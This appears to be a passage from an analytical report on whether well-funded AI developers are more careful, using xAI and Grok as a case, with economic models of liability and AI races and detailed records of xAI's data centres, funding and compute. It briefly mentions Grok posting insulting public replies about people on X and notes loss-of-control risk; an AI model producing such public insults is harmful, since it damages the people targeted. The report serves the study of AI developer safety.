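# xAI and whether resources make an AI developer careful

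## xAI, Grok and the question the case can answer

xAI is an American artificial intelligence company that makes Grok, a family of large language models and the chatbot that runs on them. (A large language model is a program that learns from vast amounts of text and can then answer questions, write prose and produce computer code.) Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, founded xAI in March 2023 with eleven researchers and announced it that July. Zou (2026), in *xAI*, a long profile for investors, treats the announcement as the founding. Its early technical leaders included Igor Babuschkin, who came from DeepMind and OpenAI, and Greg Yang, who came from Microsoft Research. Within about two years xAI had joined OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the front rank of AI developers, with very large computing clusters and little published work on safety.

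Musk helped found OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in 2015 and left its board in 2018. *'Space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale'* (Condon and O'Brien, 2026) traces xAI partly to his dislike of that company. According to Zou, Musk had worried about AI since 2012, saw OpenAI's closed models and dependence on Microsoft as a betrayal, and set up xAI as a challenger that would stress transparency, safety and human values. If Zou is right, one might expect more care from xAI than from an ordinary start-up. Another reason to expect care is that xAI began as a Nevada public-benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors weigh a public benefit alongside profit, though it had given up that status by May 2024.

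### How people use Grok

People can talk to Grok privately, in a phone app or on a website. In October 2024, xAI opened an application programming interface (API), which lets software firms' programs send requests to its models and get answers back. Grok also answers in public on X, formerly Twitter. A user mentions Grok's account under a post, and the reply appears in the thread, where anyone can read it.

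Grok started on X in November 2023 as an extra for paying subscribers. All users got limited free access in December 2024, and at about that time a Grok button appeared on posts so that readers could ask for background or a summary. Zou describes X as both a way for xAI to distribute Grok and a place to test it.

Grok's public replies matter for safety because a bad one reaches everyone who reads the thread, sometimes including the person it is about, rather than one person in a private chat. Grok also draws on recent posts when it answers, so its output can depend on what X users have just written, and no test before release can fully cover that. xAI can also attach different instructions and filters to the app, the API and the X account. A result that researchers obtain through the API may not hold for the X account, and a scandal on X may involve a fault that does not affect API customers.

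Under the Grok name, xAI now sells an image and video generator, a voice service and a coding tool, Grok Build, as well as its chatbot, which Tesla has put in its cars. SpaceX bought Cursor, a rival coding tool popular with programmers, in August 2026. Cursor was renamed Grok Build at the end of November, according to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026).

### Owners and names

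On 28 March 2025 xAI bought X in exchange for shares, and a new holding company took ownership of both. Musk already controlled both businesses, but the merger put Grok's developer and the network that carries its public replies under one owner, so a faulty model's replies would reach their audience without passing through an independent platform.

SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026 in another share deal, which put Grok, X and the satellite network Starlink in one company. Condon and O'Brien reported that Musk justified the purchase with a plan to run AI data centres in orbit on solar power. In May he said that xAI would stop existing as a separate company and become SpaceX's AI division. SpaceX listed its shares on Nasdaq on 12 June.

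The stock listing obliged SpaceX to publish its accounts and risks, but it gave new shareholders little say. SpaceX told investors in its amended prospectus that Musk could elect a majority of the board for as long as he held most of the votes of one class of shares, and the rest of the board for as long as he held most of the votes overall. Nasdaq's rules exempt such a "controlled company" from some corporate governance requirements, and SpaceX said it intended to use those exemptions.

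xAI became SpaceXAI on 6 July 2026 (Gizmodo, 2026). On 29 September President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", and on 4 October Musk agreed, in a reply to a user on X, to rename SpaceXAI as SpaceXSI. He gave no date, according to Constantin's *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump's AI order* (2026). The company was using the new name on its website by 22 October, when it published *Introducing the SpaceX Super Intelligence Partner Network* (SpaceXSI, 2026). Most of the record dates from before these changes, so "xAI" here means the developer of Grok, whatever its name at the time.

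xAI's leadership also changed. By the end of March 2026 all eleven of Musk's co-founders had left, and in April Michael Nicolls, a Starlink executive, became president. In late 2026 xAI has the same controlling owner and main product as in 2023, but few of the same leaders.

### The main Grok models

- Grok-1: November 2023
- Grok-1.5: May 2024
- Grok-2: August 2024
- Grok 3: February 2025
- Grok 4: July 2025
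- Grok 4 Fast: September 2025
- Grok 4.1: November 2025
- Grok 4.20: February 2026
- Grok 4.3: April 2026
- Grok 4.5: July 2026
- Grok 4.6: August 2026
- Grok 4.7: September 2026

Grok 4.5 was the first model that the company trained with Cursor, according to Moon's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026). Releases then came faster. Grok 4.6, which the company described in SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026), followed five weeks later, and Grok 4.7 came less than six weeks after that. Such short gaps leave little time for testing if a developer finishes one model before starting the next, though developers often overlap the work. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) reported that Grok 4.8 was still in training on 10 November.

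### Terms used in AI safety

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time of its release. Grok 3 was a frontier model in February 2025, but a model of the same ability released now would be far behind the frontier.

Developers worry about a few severe risks from such models: help with biological or chemical weapons, help with serious cyberattacks, and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on these risks. It states which risks the developer tests for, what results it will accept, and what it will do when a model exceeds those limits.

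Suppose a developer commits in its framework to withhold any model that would give a novice real help in making a dangerous virus, unless something reliably blocks that help. Before a release, its staff run a *dangerous-capability evaluation*, a test of whether the model could help to cause severe harm. They might ask it to find the error in a failed laboratory procedure and compare its answers with those of trained virologists. Ideally they test a version that does not refuse, because refusals would hide what the model knows.

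If the score is too high, the developer needs *safeguards*, meaning anything that stops a model from giving harmful help. Staff can train the model to refuse certain requests, or add a filter, often a smaller model, that checks questions and answers. They can also write a rule into the *system prompt*, the operator's standing instructions, which the model receives before the user's message and which users normally do not see. An operator can edit a system prompt in minutes without retraining anything, which makes both repairs and mistakes easy. Staff then test the model again, acting as attackers who try to talk it out of its refusals. Finally, the developer reports the tests and safeguards in a *model card* (some developers call it a system card), which it publishes with the model.

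Readers of company announcements can easily confuse a test of safeguards with a test of capability. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) reports that the model let through 3.3% of risky requests on HackerBench, the company's own benchmark for misuse in hacking. That figure measures how often the safeguards failed on one set of requests. Only a dangerous-capability evaluation would show how much damage somebody who got past them could do with the model.

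### What one company can show

To compete in building frontier models, Zou writes, a developer needs hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, dedicated networks to connect them, large supplies of data and elite researchers, and each generation of models costs more than the last. Some people expect the best-funded developers to be the careful ones, and conclude that high costs will keep the most capable systems in safe hands.

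That conclusion requires both that only rich developers can reach the frontier and that rich developers are careful. xAI could afford to reach the frontier, so its behavior after it spent the money tests the claim that rich developers are careful.

Resources here are the capital, computing power and staff that a developer can use. Outsiders can estimate capital from financial filings and funding announcements, computing power from counts of chips and megawatts, and staff from headcounts. These estimates are rough, but they are good enough to show that xAI was rich.

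Caution is harder to define. It means care that an outsider can observe: tests before release, published findings, safeguards that work, staff whose job is safety, and correction after failures. Any of these signs can mislead. A developer may test a model and keep the results private, so a missing model card proves that it didn't publish but only suggests that it didn't test. A developer can also publish a long, candid card and still have weak safeguards. Quick repairs after a scandal count in a developer's favour, but a developer that needs them repeatedly has probably skipped something earlier. A judgement about caution is more reliable when several signs agree.

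The definition of a careful developer does not include intentions. Musk has warned about the dangers of AI for more than a decade, so a definition that counted concern would have made xAI careful before anyone had looked at its releases.

In its strict form, the claim about rich developers is that every developer with the resources to build frontier models is careful. A single developer that has those resources and is not careful refutes it. If xAI had turned out to be exemplary, that would have been consistent with the claim, but nobody could have inferred from it how the next rich developer would behave.

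The hope about high costs depends on a rule almost this strict, even if it may seem unfair to hold anyone to it. If one careless developer releases a model that helps someone build a weapon, the good conduct of all the others does not undo the harm. If rich developers only tended to be careful, such a release would be less likely. That would be worth having, but it would not justify treating the price of entry as protection.

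Whether a lapse at xAI counts against the rule depends on when it happened. In late 2023 the company was a start-up with a chatbot that it described as an early beta, so a lapse from that time is weak evidence about rich developers. Lapses count fully from about Grok 3 onwards, when xAI already had its first large cluster. The test also needs a fixed standard of care, since anyone could otherwise save the rule by lowering the standard until xAI meets it. The most natural standards are what xAI promised and what its rivals did for models of the same period. Wealth may still bring care eventually, but no evidence could count against that claim unless its defenders set a deadline.

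One exception does not refute the weaker claim that richer developers tend to be more careful. Testing that claim would require comparing many developers, and there are few at the frontier. It is even harder to establish whether money makes a given developer more careful than it would otherwise have been, because nobody can observe an xAI with a tenth of the funds. The nearest substitute is the company's own early years, but between 2023 and 2026 its ownership, its management and the laws on AI all changed along with its budget.

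xAI is also unusual among frontier developers in how far one man controls it, and a careless record might owe more to that control than to wealth. This would not save the strict rule, which makes no exception for companies with a dominant founder. It does limit what anyone can infer from xAI about a rich developer with an independent board.

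## Theory: why a rich developer might be more careful, or less

Economic theory gives reasons to expect a rich company to be either more or less careful than a poor one. Arguments about liability and reputation apply to any firm that can hurt people, and evidence on them comes from industries with long accident records. Other arguments treat AI development as a race. The two groups lead to different predictions about how a developer like xAI will behave once it has money, so its record can count for or against them.

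### Paying for harm

A company that expects to pay for the damage it does has a reason to prevent it. That reason weakens if the damage could exceed everything the company owns. Lawyers call a party "judgment-proof" when it cannot pay in full what a court orders. Shavell pointed out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that someone with $30,000 in assets will treat an accident that brings $100,000 of liability the same as one that brings $30,000, because either would take everything.

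In Shavell's model, a company spends x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that would cause a fixed loss L. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)L. If a company has no insurance, has assets y smaller than L, and must pay for any accident it causes, whether or not it was at fault, it can lose only y. It therefore minimises x + p(x)y and takes less care than is best for society. Shavell proved that such a company takes no care if its assets are low enough, and that above that point its care rises with its assets.

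Suppose a precaution costs $2 million and cuts the chance of a $1 billion accident from 2% to 1%. It prevents $10 million of expected harm, so it is well worth having. A company with $1 billion will buy it, because its expected loss falls by the full $10 million. A company with $150 million can lose no more than that, so its expected loss falls by only $1.5 million and it is better off without the precaution.

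The poorer company behaves differently under a negligence rule, where it pays only if it took less than due care. If due care means buying the precaution, the company buys it, because doing so cuts its expected liability from $3 million to nothing. Shavell found that a negligence rule therefore leads to proper care at lower levels of wealth, though very poor companies still neglect it. The rule works only if a court can tell what due care is, which is harder for a new kind of AI model than for a boiler.

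On this argument xAI should have grown more careful as it grew richer, at least about harms that it could pay for. But what counts is wealth relative to the possible harm. Shavell's own example is an electric utility worth $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. An engineered epidemic could cost more than any AI developer owns, and for harm on that scale the richest developer is judgment-proof too. Size may even dull the incentive. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes "charity hazard", in which a firm takes less care because it expects the government to rescue it. (Trout works for a company that underwrites AI insurance, and recommends an insurance mandate.)

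A parent company is not normally liable for a subsidiary's debts, and Shavell lists making it liable among the possible remedies. Now that xAI has joined SpaceX, people harmed by xAI may be able to recover far more money, but only if the law treats xAI as part of SpaceX or a court disregards the legal separation between them.

### Reputation and the cost of safety work

A developer with many customers can lose them after a scandal, whereas an unknown start-up has little reputation to damage. But Trout argues that market forces reinforce liability mainly in product accidents, where the victim is a customer who can go elsewhere, and much less when a company harms outsiders. A person whom Grok insults in a public thread on X may never have paid xAI anything, and the same is true of the victim of a cyberattack planned with a chatbot's help.

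Trout also notes that AI developers share a reputation. An accident comparable to the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 would hurt the whole industry, so the developer that caused it would bear only part of the loss. Reputation therefore gives each developer some reason to be careful, but less than would be best for the industry.

Wealth also makes a safety team easier to afford. Safety researchers and testers cost money, much of it before a product earns anything, but a company that spends billions on chips can employ a large team for a small fraction of its budget. It is less clear whether the company gains enough from hiring one, because rivals can use much of what the team discovers. Trout expects developers to underinvest in safety research for that reason.

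### Evidence from airlines and mines

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested the link between money and safety using data on 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She related each airline's accidents each year to its operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a share of sales) the year before, because a crash itself reduces profit. She also controlled for the number and length of flights, the airline's experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and whatever affected all airlines in the same year.

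Rose found that an operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For an airline with the average record of the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate was imprecise, with a standard error more than half its size. It became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years, which makes it harder to argue that good management explains both the profits and the safety.

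The effect was strongest among the smaller carriers. For the largest ones, Rose found no clear relation between profit and accidents, and she suggested that they may be less short of cash or that federal inspectors may watch them more closely. This makes the study hard to apply to a company as rich as xAI. Profit margin also differs from wealth, because a developer funded by investors can have an enormous budget and no profit.

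Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that accidents were most likely when an airline was close to its profit target, according to BYU. An accident became 7% less likely for every 10% that results were above or below the target. Madsen suspected that people take risks to reach a goal when they are close to it, often without noticing. If that carries over to AI, a launch date or a rival's benchmark score might affect how careful a developer is more than the size of its budget does.

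Outside aviation, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) found in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* that injury rates rise when a firm has more debt or unexpectedly loses cash, and fall when it unexpectedly gains cash. This is decent evidence that a shortage of money makes firms less safe. It doesn't establish that a boom makes them safer, because a boom also changes things other than how much money a firm has.

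Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, separated the two effects in American metal mines. When the price of a metal rises, its mines can afford better equipment, but each hour of safety training costs them more in lost output. Over three decades and 16 metals, a 1% rise in price led to 0.15% more injuries per full-time worker and 0.13% more violations of safety and health rules. The researchers then looked at mines whose owner also had a mine producing a different metal. When the price of that other metal rose, the owner had more cash to share among its mines, but the first mine's output was worth no more than before, and injuries at the first mine fell.

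So money did improve safety in the mines, but the rising value of production did more to harm it. In an AI boom, investors give a developer the money to test a model thoroughly, but each week of testing also loses it more users and attention than it would in a quiet market. Mining injuries are very different from chatbot misuse, and the balance between the two effects could easily differ. Still, the study shows how the same boom can make a company both richer and less careful.

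### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, took the value of speed to its extreme. They imagined several teams competing to build the first true AI, on the assumption that it would be powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a strong reason to finish first, and can get ahead by skimping on safety. The model uses these quantities:

- c is a team's capability, which the model draws at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters more to the result than risk-taking.
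- s is the team's level of safety, which it chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- e is enmity, from 0 (a team does not mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Each team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so the losers' precautions don't affect the outcome. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e.

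When the teams know one another's capabilities, the strongest always wins, and its safety depends on its lead. If the gap between the two best teams is Δ, the follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. Winning that way is worth just under s − Δ to the follower, where s is the leader's safety. If the follower holds back, the leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the follower. The follower therefore gains nothing by overtaking as long as s − Δ is no greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition, which is s = Δ/e, or full safety if Δ/e is above 1.

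Here are two races with enmity at 0.5:

| | Clear leader | Close race |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's capability | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Follower's capability | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Gap (Δ) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Leader's safety (Δ/e) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Chance of disaster | 20% | 80% |

When the leader is clearly ahead, its score is 2.0 − 0.8 = 1.2. The follower can beat that only by cutting its safety below 0.4, and winning that way is worth less than 0.4 to it. Holding back is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the follower holds back.

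If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8 in the close race, the follower could win with a level just under 0.7, which would be worth far more to it than the 0.4 it gets by holding back. The leader has to go down to 0.2 before the follower no longer gains by undercutting it. The leader is as capable here as in the other race but has a smaller lead.

Enmity similarly reduces safety. If the clear leader faces a rival with enmity 1 instead of 0.5, the leader's safety falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and the chance of disaster rises to 60%. With enmity at 0.4 or below, the leader can maintain full safety. This is relevant to xAI because Musk founded the company partly out of dislike for OpenAI.

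New entrants also usually raise the chance of disaster. When enmity and μ are both 1 and all capabilities are known, the average chance is two in three with two teams and three in four with three.

### What money does in a race

Money is not a variable in this model, so it can matter only by changing capability, and the result depends on where a team starts. Suppose the follower in the first race spends heavily and raises its capability from 1.6 to 1.9. The gap shrinks, and the leader's safety falls from 0.8 to 0.2. If the follower keeps spending until it reaches 2.4, it becomes the leader with a gap of 0.4 and can itself maintain a safety level of 0.8. Its spending therefore makes the race more dangerous while it is catching up, but safer once it is well ahead.

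Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability. With two teams and enmity at 0.5, each team sets its safety at its capability divided by 1.5, up to a maximum of 1. A team with capability 0.3 chooses 0.2, and a team with capability 1.2 chooses 0.8. The weaker team takes more risks because it needs them to have a chance of winning. If money buys capability quickly, a rich team should become careful soon after it spends. Until the spending has worked, a rich latecomer is still a weak team and may take less care to catch up.

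The model leaves a lot out. It has a single finish line, whereas real developers release a new model every few months and can repair some of their mistakes. It also assumes that safety only slows developers down. A later race model, *To regulate or not* (2019), adds a financial cost, so teams that develop safely both spend more and move more slowly than teams that ignore safety. A rich developer can easily afford the expense, but it still loses time.

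*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that matches people across most mental tasks. In the model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Whether it also raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the market is above or below a critical size. Above that size, firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. The model therefore doesn't support a general rule that richer firms are safer.

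A firm's position in the race matters again in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which models two firms that continuously adjust their speed while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. If the danger is great enough, the firms can sometimes restrain themselves without a regulator. In the restrained pattern the paper studies, the leader pauses when it gets too far ahead of safety knowledge, while a firm that is behind always races. The follower's racing adds no danger until it catches up, because danger in the model depends only on the most capable system. That assumption is reasonable for a catastrophe that only the most capable system could cause, but it fits poorly with harms that a less capable chatbot can cause just as easily.

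There is little direct evidence that people behave this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 online participants played companies in a two-player race. Each round, a player chose either Safe, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps and earned more immediately but raised its risk of losing everything if it won or tied. The results supported neither of the main preregistered hypotheses. Behaviour did not differ between maximum risks of 60% and 90%, and a player's taste for risk did not predict unsafe choices.

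In a further, exploratory analysis, players chose Unsafe more often after their opponent had done so. They also tended to choose it less when ahead, but this result barely reached statistical significance in one version of the analysis and missed it in another. The estimated effect was also reversed for players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves. The experiment gives a little support to the idea that a latecomer will take more risks out of desperation, but its players had no company, staff or reputation to protect.

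### When one founder decides

In all these arguments, a company is a single decision-maker that weighs its own gains and losses, but the people who decide may not be the ones who lose. Directors who answer to many shareholders have some reason to stop a reckless project, because an accident would cost those shareholders money. Musk controls SpaceX's board through his votes, so outside shareholders can share in the losses but can't make the company more careful. Whether the company uses its funds for safety depends largely on him.

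That would matter less if founders judged risk accurately. Trout lists overconfident, optimistic founders as a separate problem in frontier AI. In the earlier example, a company with $1 billion gained $10 million from a $2 million precaution. If its founder thinks the accident is ten times less likely than it is, the apparent gain shrinks to $1 million. That is less than the precaution costs, so the founder turns it down, as a company with far fewer assets would.

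Founder control can also make a company more careful. A founder who fears AI can delay a launch or pay for safety research that ordinary shareholders would consider a waste, and no one can outvote the decision. Musk's long record of warnings about AI made it reasonable to hope for this in 2023. Founder control therefore makes a company's care depend on one person's priorities, which a larger budget may not change.

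### Predictions for xAI

xAI started late and then spent heavily, so the accounts lead to different expectations.

| Account | What care depends on | Prediction for xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Liability (Shavell) | Assets compared with possible harm | More care as it grows richer, except about catastrophes it could never pay for |
| Means to pay (Rose; Cohn and Wardlaw) | Cash available for safety | More testing and safety staff after large funding rounds |
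| Cost of delay (Charles and colleagues) | Value of releasing sooner | Less care during a boom, despite the extra money |
| Race (Armstrong and colleagues) | Lead over rivals | Little care while catching up or level; more after gaining a clear lead |
| Founder control (Trout, on overconfidence) | Musk's priorities and judgement of risk | Care that follows his decisions more than the budget |

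## Construction, funding and benchmark records: how xAI reached the frontier

Most of these predictions depend on when xAI became rich and when, if ever, it took a clear lead over its rivals. Satellite images, securities filings and public leaderboards give fairly good dates for both.

A developer turns money into capability mainly by buying computing power. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks, and a larger training run generally produces a better model if the data and methods keep pace. In 2024 xAI was short of these chips. Musk said that July that Grok-2 had trained on 24,000 chips rented from Oracle, a software and cloud company. He said xAI would build its next system itself because it could catch up only by being faster than every other AI company. In the race model's terms, xAI was a follower that had decided to catch up with the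 leaders by spending money.

### Colossus

xAI built the new system, Colossus, inside a disused factory in Memphis, Tennessee. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock listing, puts the first cluster at about 100,000 chips and 130 megawatts, online after 122 days. The chips were H100s, then the standard AI chip from the manufacturer Nvidia. SpaceX compares the 122 days with the two years that a 100-megawatt data centre usually takes. That benchmark is for construction on an empty site, whereas xAI started with a building, but even with that advantage it was very quick.

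xAI then doubled the cluster to 200,000 chips in 92 days, according to *Our gigafactory of compute*, a page on its website. The same page gives 276 days from groundbreaking in May 2024 to full scale in February 2025, about two months longer than the two advertised construction periods combined. It also gives the number of chips as 180,000 in one place. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) puts the total by September 2025 at roughly 200,000 H100s and H200s (a version with more memory) plus 30,000 of the newer GB200s, with a power demand of around 300 megawatts.

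Epoch AI, a research group, estimates from satellite images and company statements that Colossus was the world's largest AI data centre by computing capacity from September 2024 to June 2025. A site in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic then passed it. xAI released Grok 3 during that period and Grok 4 about two weeks after it ended.

### The gas turbines

The Memphis grid could not supply that much electricity at short notice, so xAI generated its own. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, dates the first mobile gas generators to about four months before Colossus started up. By May 2025 the site was drawing 150 megawatts from the grid, and xAI had asked for another 150. Epoch AI believes mobile gas turbines supplied most of the power while Grok 4 was training.

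Such turbines give off nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, and the nearest neighbourhoods already had poor air. xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines in January 2025, months after it started running turbines at the site. That spring the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal charity, photographed the site from the air and counted 35. Its heat images suggested that 33 were running, although the mayor of Memphis had said only 15 were.

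The legal dispute was over whether temporary turbines need a permit. The county health department had treated them as exempt for their first 364 days on the site. The lawyers replied that federal clean-air law has no such exemption for turbines of that size, and in June 2025 they gave notice of intent to sue on behalf of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. xAI said its temporary generators complied with all applicable laws. In July the county granted a permit for 15 turbines.

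For its second Memphis data centre, xAI bought a former power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, and sent electricity from there to the site by transmission line. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a running record of the construction, suggests that xAI may have put its turbines just across the state border to get faster approval. In February 2026 the same lawyers gave notice of a second suit, over 27 turbines at Southaven that had no air permit. Mississippi's regulator considered them temporary and therefore exempt.

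In its prospectus, SpaceX describes the on-site power as a competitive advantage and its ability to build it this quickly as proven. It also told investors that it cuts its grid use when the community needs power and will pay for the grid upgrades its data centres require.

The dispute was about air pollution, so it is not direct evidence of how xAI tests its models, but it does show what the company did when a safeguard would have slowed it down. xAI could easily have afforded the permits and pollution controls, but waiting for them would have delayed Colossus by months. That fits the cost-of-delay account better than the idea that a company with more cash takes more care. In xAI's favour, the company was relying on an exemption that local officials recognised.

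### Colossus 2

Work on the second data centre began in February 2025. SpaceX says the site's first cluster took 91 days and its second 64. Epoch AI's images show land clearing at the end of February and turbines still not fully connected on 8 September, so the first cluster came online more than six months after work began. The 91 days must therefore start from a later point.

The table lists Epoch AI's estimates for each stage alongside the chips SpaceX reported. "H100 equivalents" means the number of H100s that would do the same work as a given set of newer chips.

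| Date | Chips added | Total capacity (H100 equivalents) | Power for computing | Estimated total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 110,000 GB200 | 278,000 | 239 MW | $9.1 billion |
| April 2026 | 110,000 GB300 | 556,000 | 490 MW | $18.6 billion |
| June 2026 | At least 220,000 GB300 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | $35.8 billion |
| February 2027 (projected) | Not stated | 1,824,000 | 1,531 MW | $58.0 billion |

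Musk's figures were higher than these. In January 2026 he announced that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt (1,000 megawatts). 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that, judging by Epoch AI's satellite image, the site had only enough cooling for 350 megawatts.

In its prospectus, SpaceX repeats the gigawatt claim in a different form, describing itself as the first company to deploy a gigawatt-scale training cluster. But the one gigawatt it reports for the end of March 2026 is the combined total for Colossus and Colossus 2. It is also a "nameplate" figure, which means the number of installed chips multiplied by the power each could draw, whether or not they are running. Epoch AI's estimates for the two sites that spring add up to about 830 megawatts. The gap is within the margin of error, since Epoch AI expects about four in five of its power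 estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

By June the exaggeration hardly mattered, because Colossus 2 was close to a gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* placed it second in the world in November, behind the Indiana site at 1,037 megawatts. For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

### Funding, spending and losses

As an independent company, xAI announced four large funding rounds:

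- May 2024: $6 billion
- December 2024: $6 billion
- July 2025: $10 billion, half of it debt
- January 2026: $20 billion

SpaceX says it raised a little over $9 billion in equity over more than two decades to develop its rockets and Starlink. xAI raised more than that in 2024 alone, so it can reasonably be called rich from the end of that year, when it was less than two years old.

The prospectus shows how the money was spent. SpaceX reports xAI and X together as its "AI segment" and recalculated earlier years' figures as if it had always owned both companies.

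| AI segment | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | $0.5 billion | $5.6 billion | $12.7 billion | $7.7 billion |
| Operating loss | $4.0 billion | $1.6 billion | $6.4 billion | $2.5 billion |

Most of the 2023 loss was presumably X's, since xAI was then a few months old. The later losses reflect xAI's growth more clearly. SpaceX attributes the increase in 2025 to cloud computing, facilities and staff. Research and development in the segment cost $5.1 billion that year, up from $1.2 billion in 2024.

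Capital spending from 2023 to March 2026 was $26.5 billion. Epoch AI's cost estimates for the two data centres in early 2026 add up to about $31.5 billion. SpaceX leases some of its equipment, which could explain part of the gap, so the totals are close enough to suggest that neither is badly wrong.

The segment's revenue was $3.2 billion in 2025, and its loss was twice that. Starlink's division made an operating profit of $4.4 billion in the same year, so after the merger xAI could draw on a profitable business as well as outside investors. The group as a whole was still "wildly unprofitable", according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026), with a net loss of $4.9 billion on revenue of $18.7 billion. xAI was never well off in terms of profit, the measure used in Rose's airline study.

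SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed in June 2026. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) called the listing the biggest initial public offering on record. Not all of the money was for AI, but the AI segment had accounted for about three quarters of the group's capital spending in the first quarter of the year.

### Renting computing power to rivals

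In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent computing power to Anthropic, one of xAI's main competitors. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic took all of the original Colossus, which has more than 220,000 chips. The prospectus gives a total of about 325,000 chips across both sites, so roughly 105,000 must be in Colossus 2. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) puts the total at nearly $45 billion. After the first three months, either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice.

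Those payments total $15 billion a year, almost five times what xAI and X together earned in 2025. Google followed in June with a contract for about 110,000 chips at $920 million a month from October, according to Bavto (2026). SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, told investors in August that such deals repay the company's investment in less than a year.

SpaceX said that it still had enough capacity for its own models, which is plausible. Colossus 2 held about 440,000 chips by June. If Google's share also comes from Colossus 2, about half of those chips remain for xAI and Cursor, and they are newer and faster than the chips used to train Grok 4.

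Computing power matters for safety because thorough testing uses it, and a developer short of chips might have to choose between testing one model and training the next. From May 2026 xAI was not short of chips, because its owner had hundreds of thousands to rent out. The rental agreements also gave each chip a clear market price, so xAI gave up rent on any it kept for testing.

### How much computing went into Grok 4

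xAI has not published the amount of computation it used to train Grok 4, but outsiders can estimate it with a simple formula:

total operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × time in seconds

Utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip achieves in practice. It is well below 100%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

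Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours. That is what 200,000 H100s would do in about 51 days, or 4.4 million seconds. An H100 can carry out about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the number format commonly used for training, and 40% is a typical utilisation for a large run. The result is:

200,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 4.4 million ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations

Epoch AI's published estimate of Grok 4's training compute is about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the most of any training run it knew of. To reach that total in the same number of chip-hours, the chips would have had to run at about 56% of their top speed. That is high, but xAI could have reached the total by using a less precise number format, which lets the chips calculate faster.

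The true figure could also be lower. xAI said that it used as much computing power for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked, as for pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text. Chips run less efficiently during reinforcement learning because they spend much of their time generating the model's attempts. If "as much" meant equal chip time, and utilisation during reinforcement learning was a third of that during pre-training, the total would be about 2.4 × 10²⁶.

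The estimates differ by a factor of two, and Epoch AI warns that its inputs come from xAI's often vague public statements. All the estimates are above 10²⁶, the threshold at which California's frontier AI law, SB 53, begins to apply to a model. Grok 3 was the first model Epoch AI estimated to have passed that threshold.

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. The cost estimate covers only the use of the chips during training, and excludes salaries and failed experiments. A $10 million safety testing programme would have added about 2% to that cost.

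### Grok 3 and Grok 4 at release

Grok 3 appeared in February 2025 and immediately topped Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. An early version was the first model to score above 1,400 there. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 reached the top about two weeks later. Because the voters were outsiders who couldn't see the models' names, xAI could not have chosen the result. But the votes measure which answers people like, and people sometimes like a confident wrong answer.

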